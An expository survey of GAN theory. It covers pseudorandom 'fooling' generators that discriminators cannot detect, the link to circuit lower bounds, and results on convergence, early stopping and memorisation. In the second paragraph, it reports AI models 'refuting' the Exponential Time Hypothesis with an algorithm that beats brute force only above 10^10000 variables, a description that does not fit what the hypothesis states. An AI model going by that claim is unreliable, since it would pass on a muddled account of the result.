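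Goldreich proposed the main candidate for a longer stretch in 2000. Each output bit is the value of one fixed function on a few randomly chosen seed bits. The evidence that it is secure is that known attacks fail. O'Donnell and Witmer (2014) showed that a version with five seed bits per output bit resists linear attacks and a powerful family of optimisation methods, even when those methods run for nearly exponential time. Chen and colleagues also cite proofs that backtracking search and statistical-query algorithms fail.

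Failed attacks do not prove the conjecture about local generators. Voss (2026), in *AI Models Independently Refute 27-Year-Old ETH Conjecture*, reported that OpenAI and Anthropic models had refuted a related hardness assumption, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which says that solving the logic problem 3-SAT takes exponential time. Anthropic's algorithm beats brute force only above $10^{10000}$ variables. Finding the seed behind a string is a problem of the same type, so for enormous seeds there are now attacks faster than trying every seed. These attacks do not refute the conjecture, which rules out only polynomial-size attacks.

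### From bits to a GAN generator

The construction starts with data that are uniformly random strings of $d$ bits, with each bit written as $+1$ or $-1$. The generator is a local pseudorandom generator rewritten as a ReLU network. The product of two bits $x_1$ and $x_2$ is $|x_1+x_2|-1$, and two ReLU neurons can compute the absolute value:

$$|t|=\max(t,0)+\max(-t,0).$$

Repeating this gives products of more bits, and every function of $k$ bits is a weighted sum of such products. So a network whose size depends only on $k$ can compute each output of the generator.

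This generator is far from the data because it has too few outputs. It can produce at most $2^m$ of the $2^d$ strings, and different strings are at least 2 apart. At least a fraction $1-2^{m-d}$ of the probability must therefore move a distance of 2 or more, so the Wasserstein distance is at least $2(1-2^{m-d})$.

To show that no polynomial-size discriminator can tell the two distributions apart, suppose that one, $f$, had a noticeably different mean on them. The difference in mean is the integral, over all thresholds $t$, of the difference in the probability that $f$ exceeds $t$. Since $f$ is Lipschitz with a polynomial constant, its outputs almost always stay within a range of polynomial length, so the difference in probability must itself be noticeable for some $t$. Testing whether $f(x) > t$ would then separate pseudorandom from random strings. A polynomial-size circuit can run this test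 by doing the network's arithmetic, which contradicts the pseudorandomness assumption.

The next step turns bits into continuous data. A block of $b$ random bits, read as a binary fraction, is within $2^{-b}$ of a uniform random number between 0 and 1. Let the data be $H(u)$, where $H$ is a ReLU network of constant depth and $u$ is a list of uniform random numbers. The fooling generator runs $H$ on pseudorandom numbers instead. Any discriminator that could detect the difference could be combined with $H$ to distinguish the pseudorandom bits from random ones, so no discriminator of polynomial size can detect it.

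For example, let the data be 100 independent numbers, each uniform between 0 and 1. At 20 bits per number, one sample takes 2,000 random bits, and the fooling generator produces them from a 100-bit seed. A lemma of Chen and colleagues implies that the generator's Wasserstein distance from the data is at least 1/2. The generator has up to $2^{100}\approx10^{30}$ distinct outputs, so the birthday paradox test would need a batch of about $10^{15}$ samples to find a duplicate. With the numbers used earlier, Arora and colleagues' corollary concerned a support of 1.6 billion.

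Finally, GANs usually take Gaussian noise as input. Chen and colleagues pass each Gaussian number through a function that is $-1$ below $-\xi$, $+1$ above $\xi$ and linear in between, which takes two ReLU neurons. The result is a random bit unless the number falls between $-\xi$ and $\xi$. With 100 inputs and $\xi=10^{-5}$, fewer than one sample in a thousand has any input in that range.

### The theorem

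The main theorem covers any target distribution that a constant-depth ReLU network of polynomial size and Lipschitz constant can produce from uniform noise, provided that it is diverse. Diverse means that the target is at least some constant Wasserstein distance from every distribution on $2^m$ points or fewer. If local pseudorandom generators exist, then for every large enough $m$ there is a ReLU network $G$ with $m$ Gaussian inputs, constant depth and polynomial size such that

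- the Wasserstein distance between $G$'s output distribution and the target is at least a constant, and
- no ReLU discriminator of polynomial size, depth and Lipschitz constant can tell them apart. (Its weights must also have polynomially many digits.)

More training data cannot help, because the second statement is about exact averages. A more flexible generator cannot help either, because the target is already the output of a network, $H$. The population loss therefore has at least two near-optimal solutions, one that matches the data distribution exactly and one that is far from it. Under the same conjecture, no class of polynomial-size discriminators has restricted approximability against all constant-depth ReLU generators. Bai and colleagues used this property to rule out mode collapse.

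The formal version for Gaussian inputs has a trade-off that the paper's introduction omits. A discriminator can find a difference in mean of at most $\varepsilon$ times a polynomial, but the generator's Lipschitz constant grows as $1/\varepsilon$ because the ramp gets steeper. Fooling steeper discriminators therefore requires a steeper generator. The trade-off disappears when the input is random bits, because the difference can then shrink faster than any inverse polynomial while the generator's Lipschitz constant stays polynomial.

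Chen and colleagues call diversity a mild condition and expect any reasonable distribution of images to satisfy it, since images do not concentrate around a few points. They prove that it holds for uniform noise and for the outputs of random leaky ReLU networks in which each layer is at least 10% wider than the one before. The condition is less obvious for photographs than they suggest, because "a few points" means $2^m$ points. If photographs varied in 30 independent directions, a grid with ten positions in each direction would have $10^{30}$ points, and many images would be fairly close to one of them.

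The theorem is also asymptotic. It does not say how large $m$ must be before a discriminator with, say, a million weights fails.

### The experiment with Goldreich's generator

Chen and colleagues tested a small version of the construction, with a 50-bit seed and a 200-bit output. They computed each output bit by applying the function O'Donnell and Witmer studied, $x_1x_2x_3\cdot(x_4\wedge x_5)$, to five randomly chosen seed bits. The data were uniformly random 200-bit strings.

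The two distributions are far apart. By a counting argument, at least 99.8% of random strings differ from every possible generator output in more than 40 of the 200 positions. The Wasserstein distance is therefore at least 12.7. For comparison, two independent random strings are about 20 apart.

The discriminators were four ReLU networks with one to four hidden layers of 200 neurons each, trained with the usual GAN loss in batches of 128. The researchers shifted the loss so that a discriminator that always outputs 1/2 has a loss of zero. All four networks' loss on fresh samples stayed above zero throughout training, so they did no better than guessing.

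This is weaker support for the theorem than it seems, because a much smaller network can tell these two distributions apart. The term $x_4\wedge x_5$ has the same value three times out of four, so each output bit is usually a product of three seed bits, up to a fixed sign. Suppose four output bits have products that together contain every seed bit an even number of times. Multiplying the four outputs cancels those seed bits, since each squares to 1, and leaves only the four $\wedge$ terms. The result averages about 1/16, compared with 0 for random strings. With 200 outputs and 50 seed bits, a random choice of inputs should contain about 13 such groups of four, and a network with a few dozen neurons can multiply four bits.

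So the trained discriminators missed a difference they had the capacity to detect, which shows a limit of gradient training rather than network size. The experiment doesn't count against the conjecture, because such groups disappear for long seeds if the number of outputs grows more slowly than $m^{3/2}$. For GANs in practice, the failure to find the pattern may matter just as much.

### Why an unconditional proof is hard

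The title includes the word "probably" because the result depends on an unproved conjecture, and a second theorem shows how hard it would be to remove that dependence. Suppose someone constructs an explicit generator that turns $m$ uniform numbers into at least a constant times $m\log m$ numbers, and proves without assumptions that small ReLU networks cannot tell its output from uniform noise. Chen and colleagues showed that this would also prove a lower bound for linear threshold circuits, which would be a new kind of result in complexity theory. A gate in such a circuit outputs $+1$ if a weighted sum of its inputs reaches a threshold and $-1$ otherwise.

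The proof first converts the generator into a pseudorandom generator for bits. A steep ramp made of two ReLU neurons can replace a threshold gate, so a ReLU network can simulate a threshold circuit of similar depth and size. If the networks cannot detect the generator's output, neither can the circuits.

Suppose a circuit must decide whether a given string is a possible output of the generator, where the string comes from the generator half of the time and is uniformly random otherwise. Almost no random string is a possible output, so a circuit that was right noticeably more than half of the time could distinguish the generator's strings from random ones. No small threshold circuit can do that, so the problem is hard for all of them, even on average.

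Known lower bounds on circuit size are far smaller than what most researchers believe to be true. The best general one, from 1997, is that a threshold circuit of depth $D$ needs about $n^{1+c^{-D}}$ wires, with $c\approx2.41$, to decide whether the number of ones among $n$ bits is odd. At depth 5 and a million inputs, ignoring constants, that is about 19% more than one wire per input. A proof that a generator fools networks slightly larger than this would improve the bound for some explicit problem.

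Chen and colleagues add that it would separate two standard complexity classes, $\mathsf{TC}^0$ (constant-depth threshold circuits of polynomial size) and $\mathsf{NC}^1$ (ordinary circuits of logarithmic depth). This seems to need a further argument. The known result, as described in *TC0 wires*, an entry in an online list of open problems, requires the lower bound to hold for a problem that is complete for $\mathsf{NC}^1$. Recognising the generator's outputs is only known to be in NP. The required bound was still listed as open on 10 August 2026.

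In 2022 Chen and colleagues judged such a proof to be extraordinarily difficult. Lower bounds have moved quickly since then:

- Chen, Tal and Wang (2026), in *Super-quadratic Lower Bounds for Depth-2 Linear Threshold Circuits*, raised the bound for depth 2 to nearly $n^{2.5}$ gates.
- Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, described AI proofs that no polynomial-size circuit of additions and multiplications computes the permanent, a relative of the determinant. These concern algebraic circuits, not threshold circuits.
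- Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI's AI Quietly Solved a 1970s Maths Problem*, reported a bound of $n$ times a power of $\log n$ for Boolean circuits that check whether all items in a list differ. For large $n$ this is smaller than the 1997 bound at any fixed depth.

None of these is the bound that the second theorem calls for, but it's no longer safe to assume that one is decades away.

### How this fits with the positive theorems

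The theorems in the earlier sections all exclude the fooling generator. Bai and colleagues' discriminator computes the log density by running the generator backwards, which requires an inverse with bounded slope. The ramp in the fooling generator sends almost every input to $+1$ or $-1$, so it has no inverse. Giving the flat parts a tiny slope would make the ramp invertible, but the inverse would be extremely steep, and so would the discriminators in Bai and colleagues' theorem. Chen and colleagues proved a statement closely related to Bai and colleagues' remark about pseudorandom functions, and showed that constant depth is not enough of a restriction.

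Stéphanovitch and colleagues require a smooth generator that stretches every direction by at least a fixed factor, and the flat parts of the ramp violate this condition too. Belomestny and colleagues similarly limit how much the generator may stretch or shrink any direction.

Other theorems place few limits on the generator but use discriminators that are much larger than polynomial. In the example with 100 uniform numbers, the Wasserstein rate of Huang and colleagues is $n^{-1/100}$. Ignoring constants, an error of 0.1 takes $10^{100}$ samples and a discriminator whose width times depth is about $10^{50}$. Such a discriminator could detect the fooling generator. The bounds in JS divergence also use very large discriminators. For densities of smoothness 3 in 100 dimensions, reducing the discriminator error in the bound of Belomestny and colleagues to 0.01 takes about $10^{33}$ weights.

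There is no conflict in low dimension, because a network whose size is exponential in the dimension can still be small when the dimension is four. In high dimension, a guarantee for discriminators of realistic size needs an assumption that excludes pseudorandom generators. Smoothness with mild constants and invertibility both exclude them, but neither is easy to check for photographs.

The result does not show that training ever finds a fooling generator. Chen and colleagues think this outcome quite unlikely and suggest that gradient training may steer the generator away from such solutions. If so, a proof that GANs learn the distribution would have to analyze the training process rather than rely on the value of the loss alone.

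### Indistinguishability as the goal

Chen and colleagues also suggest that closeness in Wasserstein distance may be too strict a goal. Suppose a hospital trains a diagnostic model on generated scans instead of real ones, and the model performs noticeably worse. Training and testing the model would then be an efficient test that tells the two kinds of scan apart. If no such test exists, the generated scans are as good as real ones for every use that runs in polynomial time. This holds even for uses that need many samples, because a standard argument replaces the real samples with generated ones one at a time.

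This is a good argument if the generator fools every efficient test. No training run can show that it does, since a GAN's discriminator is only one test, and the second theorem suggests that a mathematical proof is also a long way off. In the experiment above, four trained networks failed to detect a generator that a simple calculation can detect.

*Generative Models of Huge Objects* (2023) makes indistinguishability the standard of success for models of objects too large to write down, and it interprets a GAN's discriminator as a cryptographic distinguisher. *Learning (Very) Simple Generative Models Is Hard* (2022) studies the harder task of learning from samples. It proves that no efficient algorithm in a broad class, those that use the data only through approximate averages, can learn every distribution that a ReLU network with one hidden layer produces from Gaussian noise. This holds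 even with only about $\log d$ neurons per output. The obstacle here is finding the right generator, whatever loss one uses.

Two papers from 2024 extend the cryptographic approach. *Hardness of Learning Neural Networks under the Manifold Hypothesis* uses Goldreich's generator to show that networks with one hidden layer can be hard to learn even when the inputs lie on a low-dimensional surface. *Diffusion Posterior Sampling is Computationally Intractable* assumes only that one-way functions exist. It shows that a diffusion model may sample quickly from a distribution but have no efficient way to sample from it given a partial measurement, such as a blurred version of an image.

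## Whether training reaches the solutions the theorems describe, 2017 to 2026

Chen and colleagues doubted that gradient training would find their fooling generator, but nobody has shown that it finds the good solutions either. Nearly all the convergence results either assume that the generator minimises the training loss exactly or add the optimisation error $\varepsilon_{\text{opt}}$ to the bound without estimating it.

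Exactly minimising the loss can also be harmful. A generator that copies the training sample has a lower loss than a perfect generator, and the rate theorem of Huang and colleagues covers generators large enough to do this. A GAN that stops short of the minimum may therefore do worse than the theorems guarantee if it misses part of the data, or better if it has not yet memorised the sample.

### Why gradient steps may not converge

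Gradient training can fail to reach the equilibrium even in a very small example. Suppose every data point is 0, the generator outputs a single number $\theta$, and the critic is the linear function $\psi x$. The critic's payoff is $-\psi\theta$, and the only equilibrium is $\theta=\psi=0$. If both players take a gradient step of size $\eta$ simultaneously, $\theta^2+\psi^2$ grows by a factor of $1+\eta^2$. With $\eta=0.1$, the pair is about 145 times as far from the equilibrium after 1,000 steps as at the start. If the players take turns, the pair circles the equilibrium indefinitely.

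The average of $\theta$ over one circle is close to the right answer, and theorists often rely on such averages. *Negative Stepsizes Make Gradient-Descent-Ascent Converge* (2025) notes that averaging does not help GANs, because a network with averaged weights is a meaningless model. Plain gradient descent-ascent converges in only a few restricted settings, such as losses that are strongly convex for one player and strongly concave for the other. *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that a GAN loss is neither convex in the generator's weights nor concave in the discriminator's, so the classical conditions for global convergence fail.

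Most positive results are local, meaning they show that training converges if it starts close enough to an equilibrium. For example, *Self-Distilling Generative Adversarial Networks* (2026) adds a penalty that pulls the generator towards a running average of its earlier weights, and proves that this stops training from circling in a model with three variables. Training starts from random weights, so a local result does not show that a GAN ever gets near an equilibrium.

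### The conjecture about optimisation and diversity

Bai and colleagues had a reason beyond their experiments to blame low diversity on poor optimisation instead of too little data. The reported training loss usually does not measure the neural-net distance, because that distance requires a discriminator trained to its optimum, whereas practitioners tune the optimiser to keep the two networks in balance. Bai and colleagues also cited anecdotal evidence that a well-trained discriminator can often tell GAN samples from real ones, as Arjovsky and Bottou had found.

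If a newly trained discriminator of the same size does much better than the original, the generator has not minimised the neural-net distance, so theorems that assume this distance is small do not apply to it.

However, this test shows only that $Q$ differs from $P$, and the difference need not be a lack of variety. A generator that produced every kind of face in the right proportion but left a faint grid over each image would also fail. Better evidence comes from changing the training while keeping the networks the same. In the R3GAN experiments on handwritten digits, changing the loss was enough to recover the missing combinations, which supports the conjecture on a simple data set. The birthday test's finding that support size grows with the discriminator fits either explanation.

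### Early stopping

Yang and Weinan E (2021), in *Generalization Error of GAN from the Discriminator's Perspective*, studied the discriminator's contribution on its own by removing the generator and letting training adjust the learned density $q$ directly at every point of the $d$-dimensional unit cube. Their discriminator is a ReLU network with one infinitely wide hidden layer. The hidden weights $(w,b)$ keep their random initial values, and training changes only the output weights. The loss is the Wasserstein GAN loss with a penalty on the squared output weights.

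For a given $q$, the best output weight for each neuron is half the difference between the neuron's mean outputs on $P$ and $Q$. This gives an explicit formula for the best discriminator. If training keeps the discriminator at its optimum and raises the density where the discriminator's output is high, the density follows the equation

$$\frac{dq_t}{dt}(x)=\int k(x,x')\,\big[p(x')-q_t(x')\big]\,dx',\qquad k(x,x')=\mathbb E_{w,b}\big[\sigma(w\cdot x+b)\,\sigma(w\cdot x'+b)\big],$$

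where $\sigma$ is the ReLU function. In actual training the sample takes the place of $p$.

The error after training for a time $t$ has two parts. With unlimited data, the root-mean-square difference between $q_t$ and $p$ is at most $N/\sqrt t$, where $N$ measures the size of the output weights needed to write $p-q_0$ as a network of this kind. With $n$ samples, the mean output of every neuron is within $C/\sqrt n$ of its true value, where $C=4\sqrt{2\log 2d}+\sqrt{2\log(2/\delta)}$ and the statement holds with probability $1-\delta$. This pushes the density off course by at most $C/\sqrt n$ per unit of time, and the rest of the equation only brings the two paths closer together. The total error is therefore at most

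$$\frac{N}{\sqrt t}+\frac{C\,t}{\sqrt n}.$$

The first term falls with time and the second grows, so the best time to stop is of order $n^{1/3}$, when the error is of order $n^{-1/6}$. Halving the error therefore takes 64 times as much data. The exponent does not depend on the dimension, whereas a model that has memorised its sample converges at a rate of only $n^{-1/d}$. Ignoring constants, a discriminator with about $n^{2/3}$ neurons is enough.

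Yang and E state this rate for the Wasserstein-2 distance, but their proof incorrectly bounds that distance by $\sqrt d$ times the root-mean-square difference between the densities. For example, suppose two equal clusters fill the first and last tenths of the unit interval, and 1% of the probability moves from one to the other. The Wasserstein-2 distance is at least 0.08, but the bound is only 0.045. The bound is valid for Wasserstein-1, so the exponent of 1/6 holds there. The correct bound for Wasserstein-2 contains a square root, which halves the exponent to 1/12. Neither exponent depends on the dimension, so the main conclusion stands.

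The constants are less favourable. With $d=3{,}072$, $N=1$ and 60,000 samples, the bound on the Wasserstein-1 distance at 99% confidence is about 23, roughly the distance between two random points in the cube. Reducing the bound to 1 would take about $8\times10^{12}$ samples.

The rate also requires $N$ to be finite, which is a strong condition for a fixed starting density. If the hidden weights cover all directions evenly, $p-q_0$ needs roughly $d/2$ derivatives. Liang's minimax rate requires smoothness that grows with dimension in the same way, and its exponent in Wasserstein-1 is close to 1/4 for densities this smooth. Yang and E consider the condition weak because many starting densities satisfy it for any given target, but choosing one requires knowing the non-smooth parts of $p$ in advance. They also cover targets that networks of this kind can only approximate. If the approximation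 error shrinks in inverse proportion to $N$, for example, the exponent falls to 1/10.

### Memorisation in the long run

Yang and E also proved that $Q_t$ converges weakly to the empirical distribution if training on the sample continues indefinitely, so the model eventually memorises its data. It comes close to $P$ first because it learns different patterns at different speeds. The difference between $q_t$ and its target is a sum of patterns, each of which shrinks as $e^{-\lambda t}$ with its own $\lambda$. Broad patterns have large $\lambda$, and the fine detail that separates a sample from a smooth density has small $\lambda$. At $t=100$, a pattern with $\lambda=0.1$ has almost vanished, while 99% of a pattern with $\lambda=0.0001$ remains.

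A stronger discriminator could remove this advantage. If gradient flow minimised the exact squared Wasserstein-2 distance to the sample, the generated distribution would take the shortest path from its starting point to the sample. Yang and E argue that this whole path suffers from the curse of dimensionality, so no stopping time would avoid it.

They also analysed training in which the density and the discriminator change at the same speed, which is closer to practice. With a mild penalty on the discriminator's values and early stopping, the error shrinks with sample size at an exponent of 1/8, so halving it takes 256 times as much data. The penalty damps the oscillation between the density and the discriminator. A fully trained discriminator would be useless in this setting. In three or more dimensions, under this penalty or simplified versions of the usual gradient penalties, its loss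 on a sample is infinite unless the model equals the sample exactly, because the discriminator's values can rise without limit at the training points.

Yang and E proved a lower bound on how long a discriminator takes to start pushing the model towards memorisation. Suppose the model already equals $P$, and $P$ is uniform on the $d$-dimensional cube. The best 1-Lipschitz critic would separate $P$ from a sample of $n$ points by a distance of order $n^{-1/d}$, and so push the model towards memorising the sample. Gradient training needs a time of at least order $n^{1-2/d}$ to find that critic, which in high dimension is nearly proportional to $n$.

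### Two readings of a weak discriminator

Arora and colleagues, like Yang and E, start from the fact that a discriminator of limited complexity can hardly distinguish $P$ from a large sample of it. Arora and colleagues concluded that the training loss cannot rule out a generator with a small support. Yang and E concluded that the loss does little to push a model near $P$ towards the sample, and they present this as an advantage.

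The two conclusions are compatible because Arora and colleagues describe which end points satisfy the loss, while Yang and E describe the path of a model that starts from a smooth density. In Yang and E's model, the density at any finite time differs from the starting density only by a smooth function, so it cannot collapse onto a few points early in training. A neural-network generator can, because a few bad steps may send many noise inputs to nearly the same image. Yang and E's result therefore explains why a GAN might not copy its training data, but it does not show whether the GAN covers all of $P$.

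Yang and E sketch how to extend their argument to ordinary GANs. The generator's gradient under the sample loss differs from its gradient under the population loss by order $1/\sqrt n$, which suggests that the two training paths separate slowly. They call this argument heuristic, because the loss is not convex in the generator and small differences may grow. Even a complete proof would show only that training on a sample resembles training on unlimited data, not that training on unlimited data finds $P$.

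### What researchers have proved for a real generator

*SGD Learns One-Layer Networks in WGANs* (Lei, Lee and colleagues, 2020) gives the clearest guarantee for an actual generator. Earlier work had shown that a GAN with a linear generator can learn a Gaussian. Lei and colleagues added an activation $\varphi$ such as tanh, so the generator is $x=\varphi(Az)$, where $z$ is Gaussian noise and $A$ is a weight matrix. They assume that the data come from a generator of the same form. Since $Az$ is Gaussian with covariance $AA^\top$, learning $AA^\top$ is enough to learn the data distribution.

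The discriminators are quadratic functions $x^\top Vx$ with a penalty of $\tfrac12\|V\|_F^2$. The best $V$ is the difference between the second-moment matrices of the real and generated data. A single gradient step of size 1 reaches it, so the game becomes an ordinary minimisation problem in $A$. This problem is not convex, but Lei and colleagues proved that it has no bad local minima when there are as many noise inputs as data dimensions and the lengths of the rows of $A$ are known. A first stage of training with a simpler discriminator learns those lengths. Random noise in the updates lets the method escape saddle points.

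The finite-sample theorem covers smooth activations such as tanh and sigmoid. Up to logarithmic factors, reaching an error of order $\varepsilon$ in $AA^\top$ requires on the order of $d^5/\varepsilon^2$ training samples and about $d^5/\varepsilon$ generated samples per step. With $\varepsilon=0.1$, that is 10 million training samples for $d=10$ and about $3\times10^{19}$ for $d=3{,}072$. The dependence on $\varepsilon$ is the best possible. The power of $d$ is probably higher than necessary, since in experiments with three to seven dimensions the method recovered the true matrix from every random start with at most 10,000 samples.

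The assumption that the data fit the generator is essential here, because a quadratic discriminator compares only second moments. If it were trained on photographs, this GAN would at best match the average products of pairs of pixel values.

### Deeper networks

Lei and colleagues also proved that the general problem is intractable, since even deciding whether a stationary point exists is NP-hard for a min-max loss that is linear in one player's variables and passes the other's through ReLU units. For generators with one more layer, the 2022 hardness result also applies to methods that use the data only through approximate averages, as GAN training roughly does. Both results concern the worst case, so a positive theorem for deeper generators would need assumptions that exclude the hard examples.

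Patel and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis (2025), in *Solving Neural Min-Max Games*, proved global convergence for a class of games between two networks with one hidden layer each. With suitable random starting weights, alternating gradient steps come within any tolerance $\epsilon$ of an equilibrium in a number of steps proportional to $\log(1/\epsilon)$. The loss must be strongly convex in one network's outputs and strongly concave in the other's, and the two sets of outputs may interact only through a product. The networks' width must be of order $n^3$ divided by the input dimension, where $n$ is the number of training examples. For 60,000 images with 3,072 dimensions, that is about $7\times10^{10}$ neurons, ignoring constants.

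GANs are one of the motivating examples, but an ordinary GAN does not meet these conditions, because its discriminator takes the generator's output as input, while the theorem assumes both networks take fixed data. The theorem also guarantees an equilibrium of the game on the training sample, and at such an equilibrium a very large generator may have memorised the training data.

Every GAN rate in the November 2026 review by Jiao and colleagues either assumes an exact minimum or leaves $\varepsilon_{\text{opt}}$ in the bound, so the gap remains. They add that the errors from training the generator and the discriminator need separate treatment, and that reaching a stationary point, where all gradients vanish, does not guarantee a loss near the minimum.

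The one-layer generator shows why. If $\varphi$ is tanh, the row lengths are unconstrained, and $A=0$, the generator always outputs zero. The second moments of its output depend on $A$ only through squares and products, so their gradient at $A=0$ is zero. With $V$ at its optimum, both players' gradients are therefore zero, although the generator has collapsed to a single point.

### Memorisation and convergence in recent theory

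A limited generator can reach the exact minimum on the sample without memorising it. Maillard and Goldt (2026) showed this for linear models in *Memorisation, convergence and generalisation in generative models*. Their data are Gaussian with variance 1 in every direction except one, where the variance is $1+\beta$. The model estimates the covariance matrix from $n$ samples and turns noise into new samples with that covariance. Without regularisation, this model is also the exact solution of Lei and colleagues' game for a linear generator.

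When the dimension $d$ is very large, the average cosine similarity between a generated sample and the closest of the $n$ training samples falls as $\sqrt{2\log n/n}$. With 1,000 training samples it is about 0.12, so memorisation disappears while $n$ is still small. Maillard and Goldt also compared two models trained on separate data sets and given the same noise. Their outputs become similar gradually, as $n$ passes $d$. Researchers had observed this convergence in diffusion models and treated it as a sign that the models had learned the distribution.

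Two models can agree while both miss the main feature of the data, here a special direction that a model finds only when the number of samples per dimension, $n/d$, exceeds $1/\beta^2$. For $\beta=0.2$ the threshold is 25, and just below it the two models' outputs already have a similarity of about 0.99. Maillard and Goldt showed that similarity between models controls the KL divergence per dimension, while finding the special direction controls the max-sliced distance, the largest discrepancy along any single direction. They also point out that two models can agree because both omit the same modes. Agreement between independently trained GANs would therefore not rule out mode collapse.

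*Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization* (Marion and Wu, 2026) reports a pattern in diffusion models similar to the one Yang and E derived. Models trained on subsets of CIFAR-10 with between 2,048 and 16,384 images first produced new images and later produced copies of training images. The time before copying began was proportional to the size of the data set. Larger models began to copy sooner but produced better images beforehand. Throughout training, the generated images were about equally far from the training and test sets, so the usual distances between sets of images did not reveal when copying started.

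Marion and Wu conclude that early stopping largely explains why large diffusion models do not memorise their training data, and that the open question is what a model learns before it starts memorising. They doubt that convergence rates for exact minimisers can answer this question, because standard networks have enough capacity to memorise. The same objection applies to rates for GANs with very large generators. It applies less to the theorems of Stéphanovitch and colleagues and of Belomestny and colleagues, which restrict the generator to a class of smooth maps, but training would have to keep the generator within that class for the theorems to apply.
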